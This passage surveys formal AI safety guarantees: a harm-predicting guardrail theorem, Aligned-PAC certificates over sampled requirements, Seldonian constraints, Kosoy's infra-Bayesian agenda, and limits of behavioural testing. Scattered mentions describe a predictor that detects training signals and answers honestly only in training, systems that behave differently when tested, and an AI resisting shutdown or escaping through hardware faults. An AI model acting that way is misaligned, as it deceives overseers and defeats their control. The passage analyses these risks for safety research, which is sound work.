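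Their design labels most training text as something a person claimed, so the predictor must estimate separately whether the claim is true. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail compares the predicted log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), with and without the release, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. Unlike the 2024 method, this guardrail averages over hypotheses instead of using the most cautious plausible one, so it depends on a conservative threshold to cover cases like the cracked pipe.

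The central theorem says that

Pr [ training produces a dangerous predictor ] ≤ C · R.

The randomness comes from the training process. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

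The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the result depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, harm occurs only if a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot misses the danger in 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single flaw, such as treating every friendly message as safe, could cause all the errors at once, and the share that makes them all might be close to 1%.

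The argument for a small C is that training gives no reward for harmful effects. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, if the features that reduce the training loss also cause harmful effects. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm it. They also can't measure R directly at the losses that matter, because a randomly initialized network almost never predicts as well as a trained one.

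The theorem measures danger by the exact posterior, not by the actual state of the world. A predictor that correctly reports the pump's average risk of 1.2% therefore counts as honest even if the pipe is cracked. The theorem does not cover misuse, harm from mistakes that are honest and uncoordinated, or the safety of larger agents built around the predictor. Someone must also define the harmful event, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition able to withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. A later section discusses that problem.

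Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the increases add up, an initial probability of one in a million rises to about 2%. The safety argument therefore needs a separate assumption that a perfectly honest predictor would stay within the limit over its whole period of use.

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's statement accompanying the paper in July, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. The paper sets out requirements for labelling the training text but doesn't supply a finished algorithm. LawZero has also published experiments on whether language models can detect dropout (the random removal of some activations) or noise added to their activations. Developers have used dropout during training, so its presence could indicate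 to a model that it is in training. A predictor with a hidden goal could use such a signal to give honest estimates of harm in training and false ones in use.

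## A certificate over many sampled requirements

A guardrail can bound the probability of harm only after someone defines harm, and the guarantee doesn't cover anything important that the definition omits. In October 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed a partial remedy they call *Aligned-PAC learning*. An evaluator tests the system on a random sample of many separate requirements and infers how it would do on the rest.

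### Why more data cannot reveal a wrong objective

An ordinary PAC bound relates the loss on sampled examples to the expected loss on the source they came from. If the loss doesn't measure something that matters, neither quantity reflects it, so the bound can be tight while the system does the wrong thing. Suppose a developer trains and tests a cow detector on pictures of cows in grassy fields, and the detector learns to recognize grass. A billion more pictures from the same fields would confirm its low error rate, but the detector would still miss a cow on sand.

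Nobody knows how to write "drive safely and comfortably" as a loss function, so developers may train a car to imitate human drivers instead. But many people roll through stop signs, and a better imitator will do the same. Rare hazards also have little effect on the average loss, which is why the more accurate of the two driving models in the section on error bounds could be far more dangerous.

The problem can disappear in mathematics. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, a sound proof checker measures exactly what people want.

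In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argued that most learning algorithms in practical use did not suffer from what they called strategic misalignment. The 2026 framework, without relying on that category, defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that guides learning. This gap can cause harm even if the system deceives no one.

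### Many requirements instead of one objective

In Aligned-PAC, a requirement consists of a loss function ℓ, a source D of situations in which to measure the loss, and a threshold τ, the highest acceptable average loss. A distribution T over requirements represents what people want. The table applies three requirements to the two driving models, using invented figures.

| Requirement | Loss | Threshold | Model A | Model B |
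|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | imitation loss, scaled from 0 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Stop signs | share of signs without a full stop | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Hazards | share of hazards that end in a collision | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

The goal is to find the model h with the lowest value of

Pr over requirements (ℓ, D, τ) from T [ average of ℓ(h, x) over x from D > τ ].

If T gives the three requirements equal weight, this probability is 2/3 for model A and zero for model B. Model A's better imitation on ordinary roads doesn't help it, because both models meet the threshold there. Hazards have a third of the weight, even if they make up only one scene in 100,000 on real roads.

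Ordinary PAC learning is the special case with a single requirement and no threshold. In the general case, the developer samples training requirements from T and examples for each. The new question is whether a system that meets the training requirements will also meet requirements it was not trained on.

### The misalignment gap

To measure this, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua square the amount by which the system's average loss exceeds each threshold, counting it as zero if the system meets the requirement. Let R(h; T) be the average of these squares over T, and R(h; T_train) the average over the training requirements. The *misalignment gap* is

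G(h) = R(h; T) − R(h; T_train).

If a system meets every training requirement but exceeds the threshold by 0.3 on half of all requirements, its gap is 0.045. A small gap isn't enough by itself, because a system that violates every requirement equally badly, in training and outside it, has a gap of zero.

Estimating the gap takes a lot of data. The simplest method needs 8·ln(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements to get within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 350,000 requirements and 70 million examples. An error of 0.01 is still large, because a system that exceeds every threshold by 0.1 has an R of only 0.01.

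With few examples per requirement, random noise can also make a system that exactly meets a threshold seem to violate it. A second method checks most requirements with a few examples and corrects for this bias by checking a smaller number of them more thoroughly. It needs far fewer examples when ε is small, but the number of requirements it must check still grows with 1/ε². Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case.

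### Six hundred requirements without a failure

Confirming that a system badly violates very few requirements is much cheaper than estimating the gap. Say that a system badly violates a requirement if its true average loss exceeds the threshold by more than a margin γ. The *margin certificate* works as follows:

1. Fix the system.
2. Draw n requirements independently from T, and k fresh examples for each.
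3. Accept the system only if its average loss on the examples is within the threshold for every requirement.

If losses lie between 0 and 1, it is enough to take

k ≥ ln 2 / (2γ²) and n ≥ 2·ln(1/δ) / ε.

A system that badly violates more than a share ε of the requirements, by weight, then has at most a probability δ of passing.

The proof again uses Hoeffding's inequality. With this many examples, a check detects a bad violation at least half the time. Each randomly drawn requirement therefore exposes such a system with probability at least ε/2, and the chance that all n checks miss the problem is at most

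(1 − ε/2)^n ≤ e^(−nε/2) ≤ δ.

For ε = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, k is 0.693/0.02, which rounds up to 35, and n is 2 × 2.996/0.01, which rounds up to 600. The evaluator therefore needs 35 × 600 = 21,000 examples, whatever the size of the network. By the rule of three, 300 requirements would be enough if the checks were perfect. The other 300 are needed because the checks may miss half of the bad violations.

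Serious failures can fall within the margin γ. If the threshold for collisions is 1%, only collision rates above 11% count as bad violations under the theorem. Reducing γ to 0.01 takes 3,466 examples per requirement, or about 2.1 million in all. For simple counts of collisions, an exact calculation gives a better result, because a car with a 2% collision rate has less than an even chance of avoiding a collision in all 35 hazards.

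Good systems can also fail. A system whose true loss is exactly at the threshold may fail about half of the checks by chance, so it has almost no chance of passing all 600. More examples per requirement make a system that is safely below its thresholds more likely to pass.

δ is also not the probability that an accepted system is bad. Suppose a company builds 100 systems, of which 90 are bad, meaning that they badly violate too many requirements. If 5% of the bad systems and 20% of the good ones pass, then on average 4.5 bad systems and 2 good ones are accepted. About 69% of the accepted systems are then bad, even though the certificate's guarantee holds.

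### A catastrophe with little weight

With ε = 0.01, a certified system can completely violate requirements that together have 1% of the weight. Suppose one requirement, with a weight of one in 10,000, is never to help anyone make a pathogen. The 600 draws have a 6% chance of including it. A system that violates only this requirement satisfies the certificate's claim but could still cause a catastrophe.

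The bound rules out a bad violation of any single requirement whose weight is above ε. Covering a requirement with a weight of just over one in a million means setting ε to one in a million, which takes about 6 million requirements and 210 million examples. A person who spent one minute checking that each requirement made sense would need about 50 working years.

The requirements must also be drawn independently from T. If an evaluator draws 600 themes and writes 10,000 variations on each, there are 6 million requirements but only 600 independent themes, much like test photographs taken from a few videos.

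Known dangers have an easier solution. The designer chooses the weights, so they can give the pathogen requirement a weight of 5%, or the evaluator can test it every time. This is an advantage over an ordinary error rate, which counts a situation only as often as it occurs. But a designer can't give extra weight to a danger they haven't thought of.

Each requirement also limits only an average, so a system could meet a threshold of one harmful answer in a thousand and still give an answer that leads to a disaster.

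### Training against the worst violations

The certificate applies to a finished system. *Proxy-boosting* is a method for training one that meets all the sampled requirements.

Minimizing the average loss can favor a model that violates a requirement. Suppose there are two requirements, both with a threshold of 0.10. One model has losses of 0 and 0.15, and another has losses of 0.09 and 0.09. The first has the lower average, 0.075, but violates the second requirement. If the second requirement gets three quarters of the weight, the first model's weighted loss rises to 0.1125, while the second model's stays at 0.09.

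Proxy-boosting finds suitable weights automatically:

1. Give all n training requirements equal weight.
2. Train a model to minimize the weighted average loss.
3. Measure the model's loss on fresh examples from every requirement and subtract the threshold.
4. Increase the relative weight of the requirements with the worst results, and return to step 2.
5. After B rounds, combine the B models into an ensemble that picks one of them at random for each use.

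The theorem makes two strong assumptions. The first is that a single model exists that meets almost every requirement in T with at least γ to spare. The second is that, for every set of weights that arises, the optimiser finds a model whose true weighted loss, not just its training loss, is within ξ of the lowest possible, where ξ is less than γ. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't claim that stochastic gradient descent always achieves this, and they leave open how a practical training method could.

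With ρ = γ − ξ, the ensemble meets all the training requirements with probability at least 1 − δ if

B ≥ 32·ln((n + 1)/δ) / ρ².

For 600 requirements, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this formula gives about 30,000 rounds even with a perfect optimiser, and each round trains a model. If ξ is 0.05, the number rises to about 120,000. Fewer rounds might work in practice, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

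The result also covers only the ensemble's average loss. If one model in a thousand crashes at every hazard and the others never do, the ensemble's collision rate is 0.1%, which is within a 1% threshold. The theorem doesn't cover requirements outside the training set, so the ensemble still needs the certificate.

### Constraints that a user has stated

Testing behaviour against separate constraints on fresh data is an older idea. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, place the constraint on the learning algorithm. Let a(D) be the model that algorithm a produces from data D, and let g be a measure of unwanted behaviour that is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. The algorithm must satisfy

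Pr [ g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where only the data are random. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories.

A typical Seldonian algorithm splits the data into two parts. It uses the first to choose a candidate model and the second to calculate an upper confidence bound on g for that candidate. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which may mean that there was too little data or that no model can meet the constraint.

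In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian university students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. UMass' *AI Safety* puts the difference between the average errors at about 0.3 points on a 4-point scale. Thomas and colleagues required this difference to be at most 0.05 points with about 95% confidence, and both versions of their algorithm stayed within this limit.

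The constraint covers only this one kind of unfairness. A model could still make much larger individual errors for women than for men, as long as those errors cancel out on average. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't address behaviour the user never considered.

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early version of the framework, also gives each constraint its own confidence level. For 95% confidence about 600 constraints at once, the union bound allows each a failure probability of 0.05/600. With Hoeffding's inequality and a margin of 0.1, this takes 470 examples per constraint, or 282,000 in all, compared with 21,000 for the margin certificate. The larger test supports a claim about each of the 600 constraints, while the smaller one supports a claim about nearly all the weight in T, including untested requirements, but can't guarantee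 that the system meets any particular low-weight requirement.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues applied the Seldonian method to language models. They trained a "cost" model on pairs of answers in which people had marked the more harmful one, then required a language model's average cost to be at most zero. With δ = 0.1, none of 30 trials produced a model that violated the constraint. If the trials had been independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%, just below the 10% that δ allows. However, they resampled their training data from a larger set, so the trials were probably not fully independent.

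The guarantee assumes that the average cost in the test follows a normal distribution and that users' prompts don't change. It also depends on what a cost of zero means. Comparisons show only which of two answers is worse, so the costs would fit the comparisons equally well if the same number were added to all of them. Harmless answers can also have negative costs, which can offset the costs of harmful ones. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 90, the average is −0.09, which satisfies the constraint.

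### Where the requirements come from

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to build a distribution that represents human intentions. Existing lists of requirements are short. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of 211 values taken from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, and keeps 66 after removing duplicates and values that were hard to test. A developer could test all 66 without sampling. The certificate becomes useful when T is much larger than any list people can check item by item.

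An AI system could generate the requirements, including their situations, losses and thresholds. If its design stays fixed and each request uses fresh randomness, an evaluator can draw independent samples from a single distribution. But the generator may miss the same problems as the system under test. For example, if neither can detect a certain kind of manipulation, even 6 million requirements may include none that forbids it. Adapting the generator to the system's failures could produce more relevant requirements, but the distribution would then change during the test, and the present theorems wouldn't apply.

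Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also leave open when training on some requirements leads a system to meet others. If the set of models is finite and the developer can measure each requirement's average loss exactly, the counting argument for ordinary PAC learning gives an answer, with requirements in place of examples. For ε = δ = 0.01, the network with a billion 16-bit parameters would need about 1.1 trillion training requirements. An 80-bit update to a fixed model, like the smallest one in the section on error bounds, would need only about 6,000, but there may be no 80-bit update that meets them all.

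Liu and colleagues provide some evidence about real models. They used two methods to train four base models to follow one value at a time, and measured how this changed the models' behaviour on all 66 values in 11,188 scenarios where two values favoured different actions. They also tried to predict the changes for 49 of the training values. The similarity between the written descriptions of two values had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with how well training on one carried over to the other. The best predictors used the models' internal activations and reached 0.45. The highest possible correlation for any measure that treats the two values symmetrically was 0.89.

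A list of requirements can seem to cover every topic in words and still leave gaps in behaviour, because values with similar descriptions may not improve together. Training on one value can also make another worse. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. In their own experiment they trained on single values, so it doesn't show what would happen after training on hundreds of sampled requirements.

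## A proof that an agent serves its user's values

A test against sampled requirements depends on a distribution that represents what people want, and nobody knows how to build one. Vanessa Kosoy, who proved the regret bound for an agent that delegates to a mentor, hopes to do without such a distribution. Her agent would work out its user's values itself, and a theorem would guarantee that it serves them well. No such theorem exists yet, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) describes a research programme that she hopes will lead to one.

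### Starting from the criterion

Kosoy looks for a mathematical criterion that would make any agent that meets it safe, and then for an algorithm that provably meets it. Many other safety researchers start with an algorithm, look for ways it could go wrong, and try to fix them. A proof doesn't remove all doubt, because its assumptions may be false. A cryptographic protocol, for example, can be proven secure and still fail if someone uses a password that is easy to guess. But a proof reduces the question of safety to whether a known list of assumptions holds.

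Her criterion uses a *utility function* U, which gives each possible course of events a number for how good the user considers it. An agent is approximately aligned if it comes close to maximizing the expected value of U according to the user's beliefs, ζ. We can write this as a bound on the regret of the agent's policy π:

max over policies π′ of E_ζ[ U | π′ ] − E_ζ[ U | π ] ≤ ε.

Although the criterion uses the user's beliefs, an AI that starts from those beliefs and then sees more evidence will make better decisions than the user could. Kosoy argues that a user choosing which AI to run would rationally choose one that meets the criterion.

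Such a bound would cover dangers that nobody had thought to list. Suppose the highest possible utility is 1, the best policy is certain to achieve it, and every catastrophe has a utility of 0. An agent with ε = 0.001 then has at most a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, whether by deceiving people, disabling its off switch or doing something no one foresaw.

However, this probability is also calculated from the user's beliefs. If the user gives a real danger a probability of one in 10,000, the agent can fail to avoid it and lose only 0.0001 by the criterion. Kosoy therefore also wants regret bounds that hold in each possible world. An average bound implies such a bound only for worlds with enough prior weight. If regret against the best policy for each world averages at most ε over the prior, then regret in a world of weight w is at most ε/w. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1 for a world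 of weight 0.01 and vacuous for one of weight 0.0001.

### A world larger than the agent

Regret bounds usually require realizability, which an agent in the real world can't expect. To plan with a hypothesis, the agent must be able to compute its predictions, so the hypothesis has to be simpler than the agent. But the world contains the agent's own computer along with everything else, including other agents. If Alice and Bob each try to predict the other by simulation, neither simulation ends.

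Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* to deal with this. In their theory, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions (one that includes every mixture of its members) instead of a single distribution. A hypothesis can therefore make definite predictions about one part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "the chance of heads is between 40% and 60%" includes the fair coin that misled a Bayesian who considered only the two extremes.

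The agent judges a policy by its result under the worst distribution in the set. For a set Φ, the best result that any policy can guarantee is

G(Φ) = max over policies π of ( min over μ in Φ of E_μ[ U | π ] ).

A learner with low infra-Bayesian regret earns nearly G(Φ) or more whenever the set Φ is one of its hypotheses and contains the true world. The learner does not need to be told in advance which sets contain the true world.

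Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a river every day. There is a bridge that is open on 90% of days, and a ferry whose captain is too complicated to model. One hypothesis includes the bridge's 90% probability but allows the ferry to run on any schedule. In the worst case the ferry never runs when the robot needs it, so G is 0.9 crossings per day. A learner with sublinear regret will average at least that in the long run, whatever the captain does.

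If the ferry runs every day, the robot could miss 0.1 crossings a day forever and still satisfy this bound. But if its hypotheses also include "the ferry runs at least 99% of the time", the robot must also match 0.99 crossings a day. The guarantee gets stronger as the hypotheses capture more of the world's regularities. The set of all possible worlds always contains the true one, but it usually guarantees nothing useful.

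Kosoy and her colleagues have proved parts of this theory. They found a consistent rule for updating such sets, and Kosoy bounded regret for bandit problems in which the average reward depends linearly on the chosen option. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy published regret bounds for a broader class of decision problems, in which each model assigns a set of distributions to every decision. Kosoy also studied learners that can give several answers at once and are counted as correct if one answer is right and none is predictably wrong.

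None of these results concerns human values. They also don't show how to find a prior that is rich enough for the real world but simple enough for efficient planning. In a later update to her agenda, Kosoy described that problem as still very much open.

### Physicalist Superimitation

*Physicalist Superimitation*, or PSI, is Kosoy's plan for using the theory to build an aligned agent. Superimitation means pursuing someone else's goals more effectively than they do. If a commuter always takes the slow train, an imitator would take it too, but a superimitator would conclude that the commuter wants to get to the city and would look for a faster way. The plan is physicalist because the agent's hypotheses describe the universe and the computations that run in it, including the user, instead of the agent's own observations.

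The simplest version has four steps:

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, find all the agents in it.
2. Identify the user among them. If there is no user, or more than one, discard the hypothesis.
3. Infer the user's utility function.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses, using in each one the utility function of its user.

For the second step, the AI could start in a room where the user reads its output on a screen and the AI watches the user through a camera. The two would then influence each other more quickly and directly than either influences any other agent. The room must not contain another agent that the AI could mistake for the user. The AI would serve the values the user had before the AI could influence them, so it would have no incentive to change the user's mind.

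These steps describe what the agent should optimize, but nobody has an algorithm that carries them out. The parts of the plan have very different standing:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Consistent updating of sets of distributions | theorem |
| Infra-Bayesian regret bounds for bandits and some broader decision problems | theorems |
| A rich prior that allows efficient planning | open problem |
| If one policy is ideal for two utility functions, the two are essentially equivalent | false as first conjectured; other versions may be true |
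| Two physicalist agents with similar priors and mostly shared evidence reach similar beliefs | informal conjecture |
| PSI serves its user's values | informal argument that depends on the conjecture above and further theory |

One early difficulty was that a physicalist agent could not give negative value to running a computation. If the user objected to a simulation of a person in pain, PSI would ignore the objection. Kosoy later called this by far the biggest problem with the framework and reported a proposed solution.

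### Five links in an alignment guarantee

Even if all the conjectures turned out to be true, a guarantee that an agent serves its user's values would have to establish five things:

1. **Target:** whose values count, and which of their values.
2. **Identification:** data and assumptions that single out those values.
3. **Optimization:** a limit on the harm that remaining errors in the learned values can cause once the agent optimizes them.
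4. **Competence:** a limit on the harm from the agent's ignorance of the world, including traps.
5. **Implementation:** evidence that the result applies to the system as built, and still applies after later changes.

If each of the five links fails with a probability of at most 1%, the union bound limits the total risk to 5%. But if even one link has no bound, there is no bound on the total risk.

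### Whose values count

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that human values don't provide a single fixed target because they differ between people, conflict with each other and change. AI systems can cause some of these changes, which Großmann calls *performative target shift*. For example, people who use AI systems every day may gradually accept the systems making decisions for them, so the systems would meet a standard that they had helped to lower.

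To avoid giving the agent an incentive to do this, PSI uses the values the user held beforehand. But if the user later changes their mind for good reasons, the agent must determine what the earlier user would have thought of those reasons.

Kosoy assumes a single user for simplicity. For groups, one candidate is *Nash bargaining*, which she already uses to combine the possible users in different hypotheses. It chooses the plan with the highest product of gains, where a person's gain is how much more they get than they would without an agreement. Suppose one plan gives two people 10 and 1 points, and another gives them 6 and 5. If both would get nothing without an agreement, the products are 10 and 30, so the second plan wins. If the first person would get 5.5 points without an agreement and the second would still get nothing, the products are 4.5 and 2.5, so the first plan wins. An agent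 could provably maximize the product in both cases, but the proof wouldn't show which starting point was fair.

Großmann discusses Gabriel and Keeling's proposal to align AI with principles that come from a fair process. He considers this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but points out that someone then has to define a fair process.

### What behaviour reveals about values

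Suppose a man on a diet eats cake every evening. He might value his health but have a weak will, or he might value cake more than health and act rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into a policy π:

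p(R) = π.

The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer already knows the person's policy π completely, so further observation can't help. Every reward function is still compatible with π, because one possible planner produces π whatever the rewards are. Whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, some compatible reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest possible.

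We might expect a preference for simple explanations to help, but some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person values nothing and would act this way regardless.
- The person values performing exactly the actions they perform.
- The person has the opposite values and always chooses the worst action.

Any explanation that reproduces π must contain about as much information as π itself, and these explanations contain hardly any more. A realistic account of a person's biases and goals is probably longer.

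Even the right explanation has a mirror image of almost the same length, with the opposite values and a planner that reverses them. If reversing everything takes three extra bits, a simplicity prior favours the right explanation over its mirror image by only 8 to 1. Observing behaviour can't change those odds, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these simplicity results semi-formal, because they depend on measuring length in a "reasonable" programming language. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people value or how they plan, which can't come from observation alone.

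Kosoy disagrees that inferring values from behaviour is essentially impossible. She proposes scoring each interpretation of a policy, which consists of values and the beliefs that go with them. The score is roughly the number of bits needed to describe a policy that does at least as well as the original by those values, minus the number needed to describe the values and beliefs.

Suppose a chess program takes a million bits to describe, no shorter program plays as well, and the goal of winning takes 10,000 bits. The goal of winning then scores 990,000. The goal "do exactly what this program does" takes about a million bits to describe, so it scores about zero. The goal of losing scores below zero, because a trivial program could lose more reliably.

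This excludes the absurd explanations by assuming that an agent values what it is good at achieving, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The assumption is plausible for a chess program, but it could imply that the man on a diet values cake more than health.

Kosoy points out that people often change irrational behaviour once they learn that it is irrational, which suggests that the behaviour didn't reflect their values. If the man stopped eating cake after someone explained the risks, this would be good evidence that he values his health. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows how he would react to the explanation. Giving his considered choice more weight than his usual one is another normative assumption. It may well be a good one, but the guarantee has to include it.

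A further problem, which Kosoy acknowledges, is that her method can probably infer values exactly only in the limit of a perfectly rational user, who would have no room for improvement. With an ordinary user, errors in the inferred values might cancel out the benefit of having an AI pursue them more effectively. She hopes to give the AI an advantage through faster computation.

### A small error with a large effect

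Some error in the learned values will therefore remain, and the next link has to limit the harm it can do. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, by Joar Skalse, who also worked on the framework for guaranteed safe AI, warns that the numerical distance between two reward functions is a poor guide to that harm. Suppose one function gives 0.001 points for telling the truth and none for lying, and another does the reverse. They express opposite preferences even though their values are almost the same. Multiplying the first function by a million changes its values greatly but leaves its preferences intact.

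A learned reward function can also be accurate on its training data and still be dangerous. The title of a 2024 paper by Fluri and colleagues states that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

An assistant can choose among a million actions, which appear equally often in its training data. The learned function is exactly right about 999,999 of them, whose true values range from 0 to 0.9. The remaining action causes a disaster and has a true value of 0, but the learned function gives it a value of 1. The average error is one millionth, yet an assistant that picks the action with the highest score will choose the disaster every time, with a regret of 0.9 per decision.

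A limit on how far the assistant departs from the training data can prevent this. Let ε be the average error on the data, and suppose that the assistant never chooses an action more than c times as often as the data contain it. The learned function can then misjudge the assistant's average reward by at most cε. If the assistant follows the policy that looks best within this limit, then

regret compared with the truly best such policy ≤ 2cε,

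because the learned function may overrate the chosen policy by cε and underrate the best one by cε.

In the example, if the assistant always chooses the same action, c is a million and the bound is 2, which is vacuous. If it instead chooses at random among the 1,000 highest-scoring actions, c is 1,000 and the bound is 0.002. Jessica Taylor called this method *quantilization*. The assistant now chooses the disaster only 0.1% of the time, but it will still probably do so at least once in a thousand independent decisions. It also performs somewhat worse, because it can't always take the best action.

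Optimization had a similar effect in experiments by Gao and colleagues, which Großmann cites. Optimizing a learned reward more strongly first improved the results, as judged by a more reliable measure, and then made them worse.

Skalse thinks a mathematical theory of how to specify goals for AI systems could be ready within about one to three years if more people worked on it. He notes that the theory wouldn't solve *inner alignment*, the problem of whether a trained system pursues the goal it was given.

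### Competence without traps

An agent that knows its user's values perfectly can still destroy what the user cares about by mistake. The two-button example showed that no agent can have a sublinear regret bound in all computable worlds. Kosoy notes that when worlds may contain traps, finding an approximately optimal plan is NP-hard, even if there are only a few possible worlds and none involves chance. A method that always found such a plan quickly could also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

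Learning can take too long even without traps. Suppose that all reward depends on entering a 40-bit password, one bit per step. An agent that knows the password needs about 40 steps, but one that doesn't has to try about 550 billion passwords on average, which takes 22 trillion steps. This world is simple to describe, so no guarantee of fast learning can hold in every simple world. Kosoy suggests treating the password as random noise that the agent can't reasonably be expected to learn, and hopes to prove better bounds for the rest of the world's structure.

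Her work on delegation uses a mentor to avoid traps. In 2021, she also proposed a weaker criterion called the *Hippocratic principle*, under which an AI must not make failure more likely than if the user worked alone. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of making an irreparable mistake in the next hour. The AI predicts what the user might do, draws five possible plans for the hour from that prediction, and carries out the one it rates highest. Even if it always picks a disastrous plan when one is among the five, the risk is at most 5%. The AI takes over only if the expected benefit to the user's project outweighs this added risk. For this to work, the AI's prediction errors must be bounded, and the user must realistically estimate the chances of success and failure.

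### Does the proof apply to the real system?

A theorem about a mathematical agent doesn't automatically apply to a trained neural network. Kosoy would consider implementations ranging from formally verified code to a system loosely based on the theory, with a convincing argument that its differences from the theory don't matter. The hardware also needs attention, because a bound on what an agent does through its intended output doesn't cover an agent that escapes through a fault in its computer.

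Developers might hope to confirm alignment by testing the finished system. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a limit on what such tests can establish under three conditions:

- The tests cover only a finite set of situations.
- The system's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested.
- There are two possible systems, for example one aligned and one misaligned, that behave identically in all the tests but differently elsewhere.

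Each test result then has the same probability for both systems, so no analysis of the results can distinguish them. The proof is short because the third condition already assumes most of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro therefore presents the result as conditional and doesn't claim that it applies to every system. Developers need to know whether their training process could produce the misaligned system, and answering that requires evidence about the process or the system's internal workings.

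Tests that closely resemble real use provide more information. Let I be the amount of information that the system's inputs give about whether it is in a test, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and let V be the largest difference between the probabilities of any kind of action in tests and in use. If tests and real use are equally common, Santos-Grueiro shows that

V ≤ √(2I).

If I is 0.005, the probability of a harmful action can be at most 10 percentage points higher in use than in the tests. Reducing this margin to one in a million would require I to be at most 5 × 10^−13. It is hard to see how a tester could show that the inputs reveal so little.

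Later updates can invalidate a proof, just as they do a test record, unless the proof also covers the process that changes the system.

A guarantee for one agent and its user may also fail to protect them when that agent interacts with others. Suppose two companies each have a perfectly aligned agent that sets prices. Each company earns 3 points if neither agent undercuts the other and 1 point if both do. If only one does, its company earns 4 and the other earns nothing. In a single encounter where neither choice affects the other, each agent serves its company best by undercutting, so both companies earn 1 point instead of 3. Großmann describes the general problem as alignment not composing. Kosoy treats guarantees for several agents as an open problem, but notes that identical agents can learn to cooperate in a symmetric game once they discover that they always make the same choice.

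### Can a regret bound avoid the hard problems?

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks Kosoy's work is valuable but doubts it will lead to a safe AI of human-level ability. If an agent had a low enough bound on regret, measured by its user's values, it wouldn't seize control of its off switch, because that would cause more regret than the bound allows. Byrnes finds this argument suspiciously easy. He expects that researchers won't be able to prove the bound without first solving the problem that the argument seems to avoid.

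Byrnes's reason concerns how an AI would come up with new ideas. To predict where a researcher's unfinished idea will lead, the AI may first need to have the idea itself. Byrnes doubts that an algorithm that only adjusts the weights of hypotheses could do this. He thinks it would need to search for useful thoughts and be rewarded in some way for finding them. Such a system may discover that staying switched on helps it find more, which could give it a reason to resist its users.

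Kosoy replies that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that goes to zero relative to some natural prior, because otherwise it wouldn't deserve to be called reasonable. She expects this to hold for deep learning too, although nobody yet knows the right prior or how quickly the regret falls. She also defends starting with strong assumptions and relaxing them later, as long as they preserve some of the core difficulty. For example, she first assumed that the user's most likely action was always the best one, but her later result on delegation doesn't need that assumption.

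The reply depends heavily on the word "natural". With a dogmatic prior, a policy of never leaving a room can be optimal, so the existence of *some* prior establishes very little. A system could also have low regret relative to a natural prior but have goals that differ from its user's. To answer Byrnes, Kosoy would need to show that the relevant prior is close to the user's beliefs and that the regret is measured by the user's values. Her 2023 agenda includes the first under *epistemic alignment*, but the argument that PSI would achieve it depends on the informal conjecture about shared evidence. Byrnes has shown only that a proof would probably have to deal directly with how the system searches for ideas, not that a proof is impossible.

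### Is alignment solvable in general?

Großmann goes further and argues that alignment has no general solution. He combines results on the difficulty of verification with evidence that monitors miss harmful behaviour, that training optimizes imperfect proxies, and that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times.

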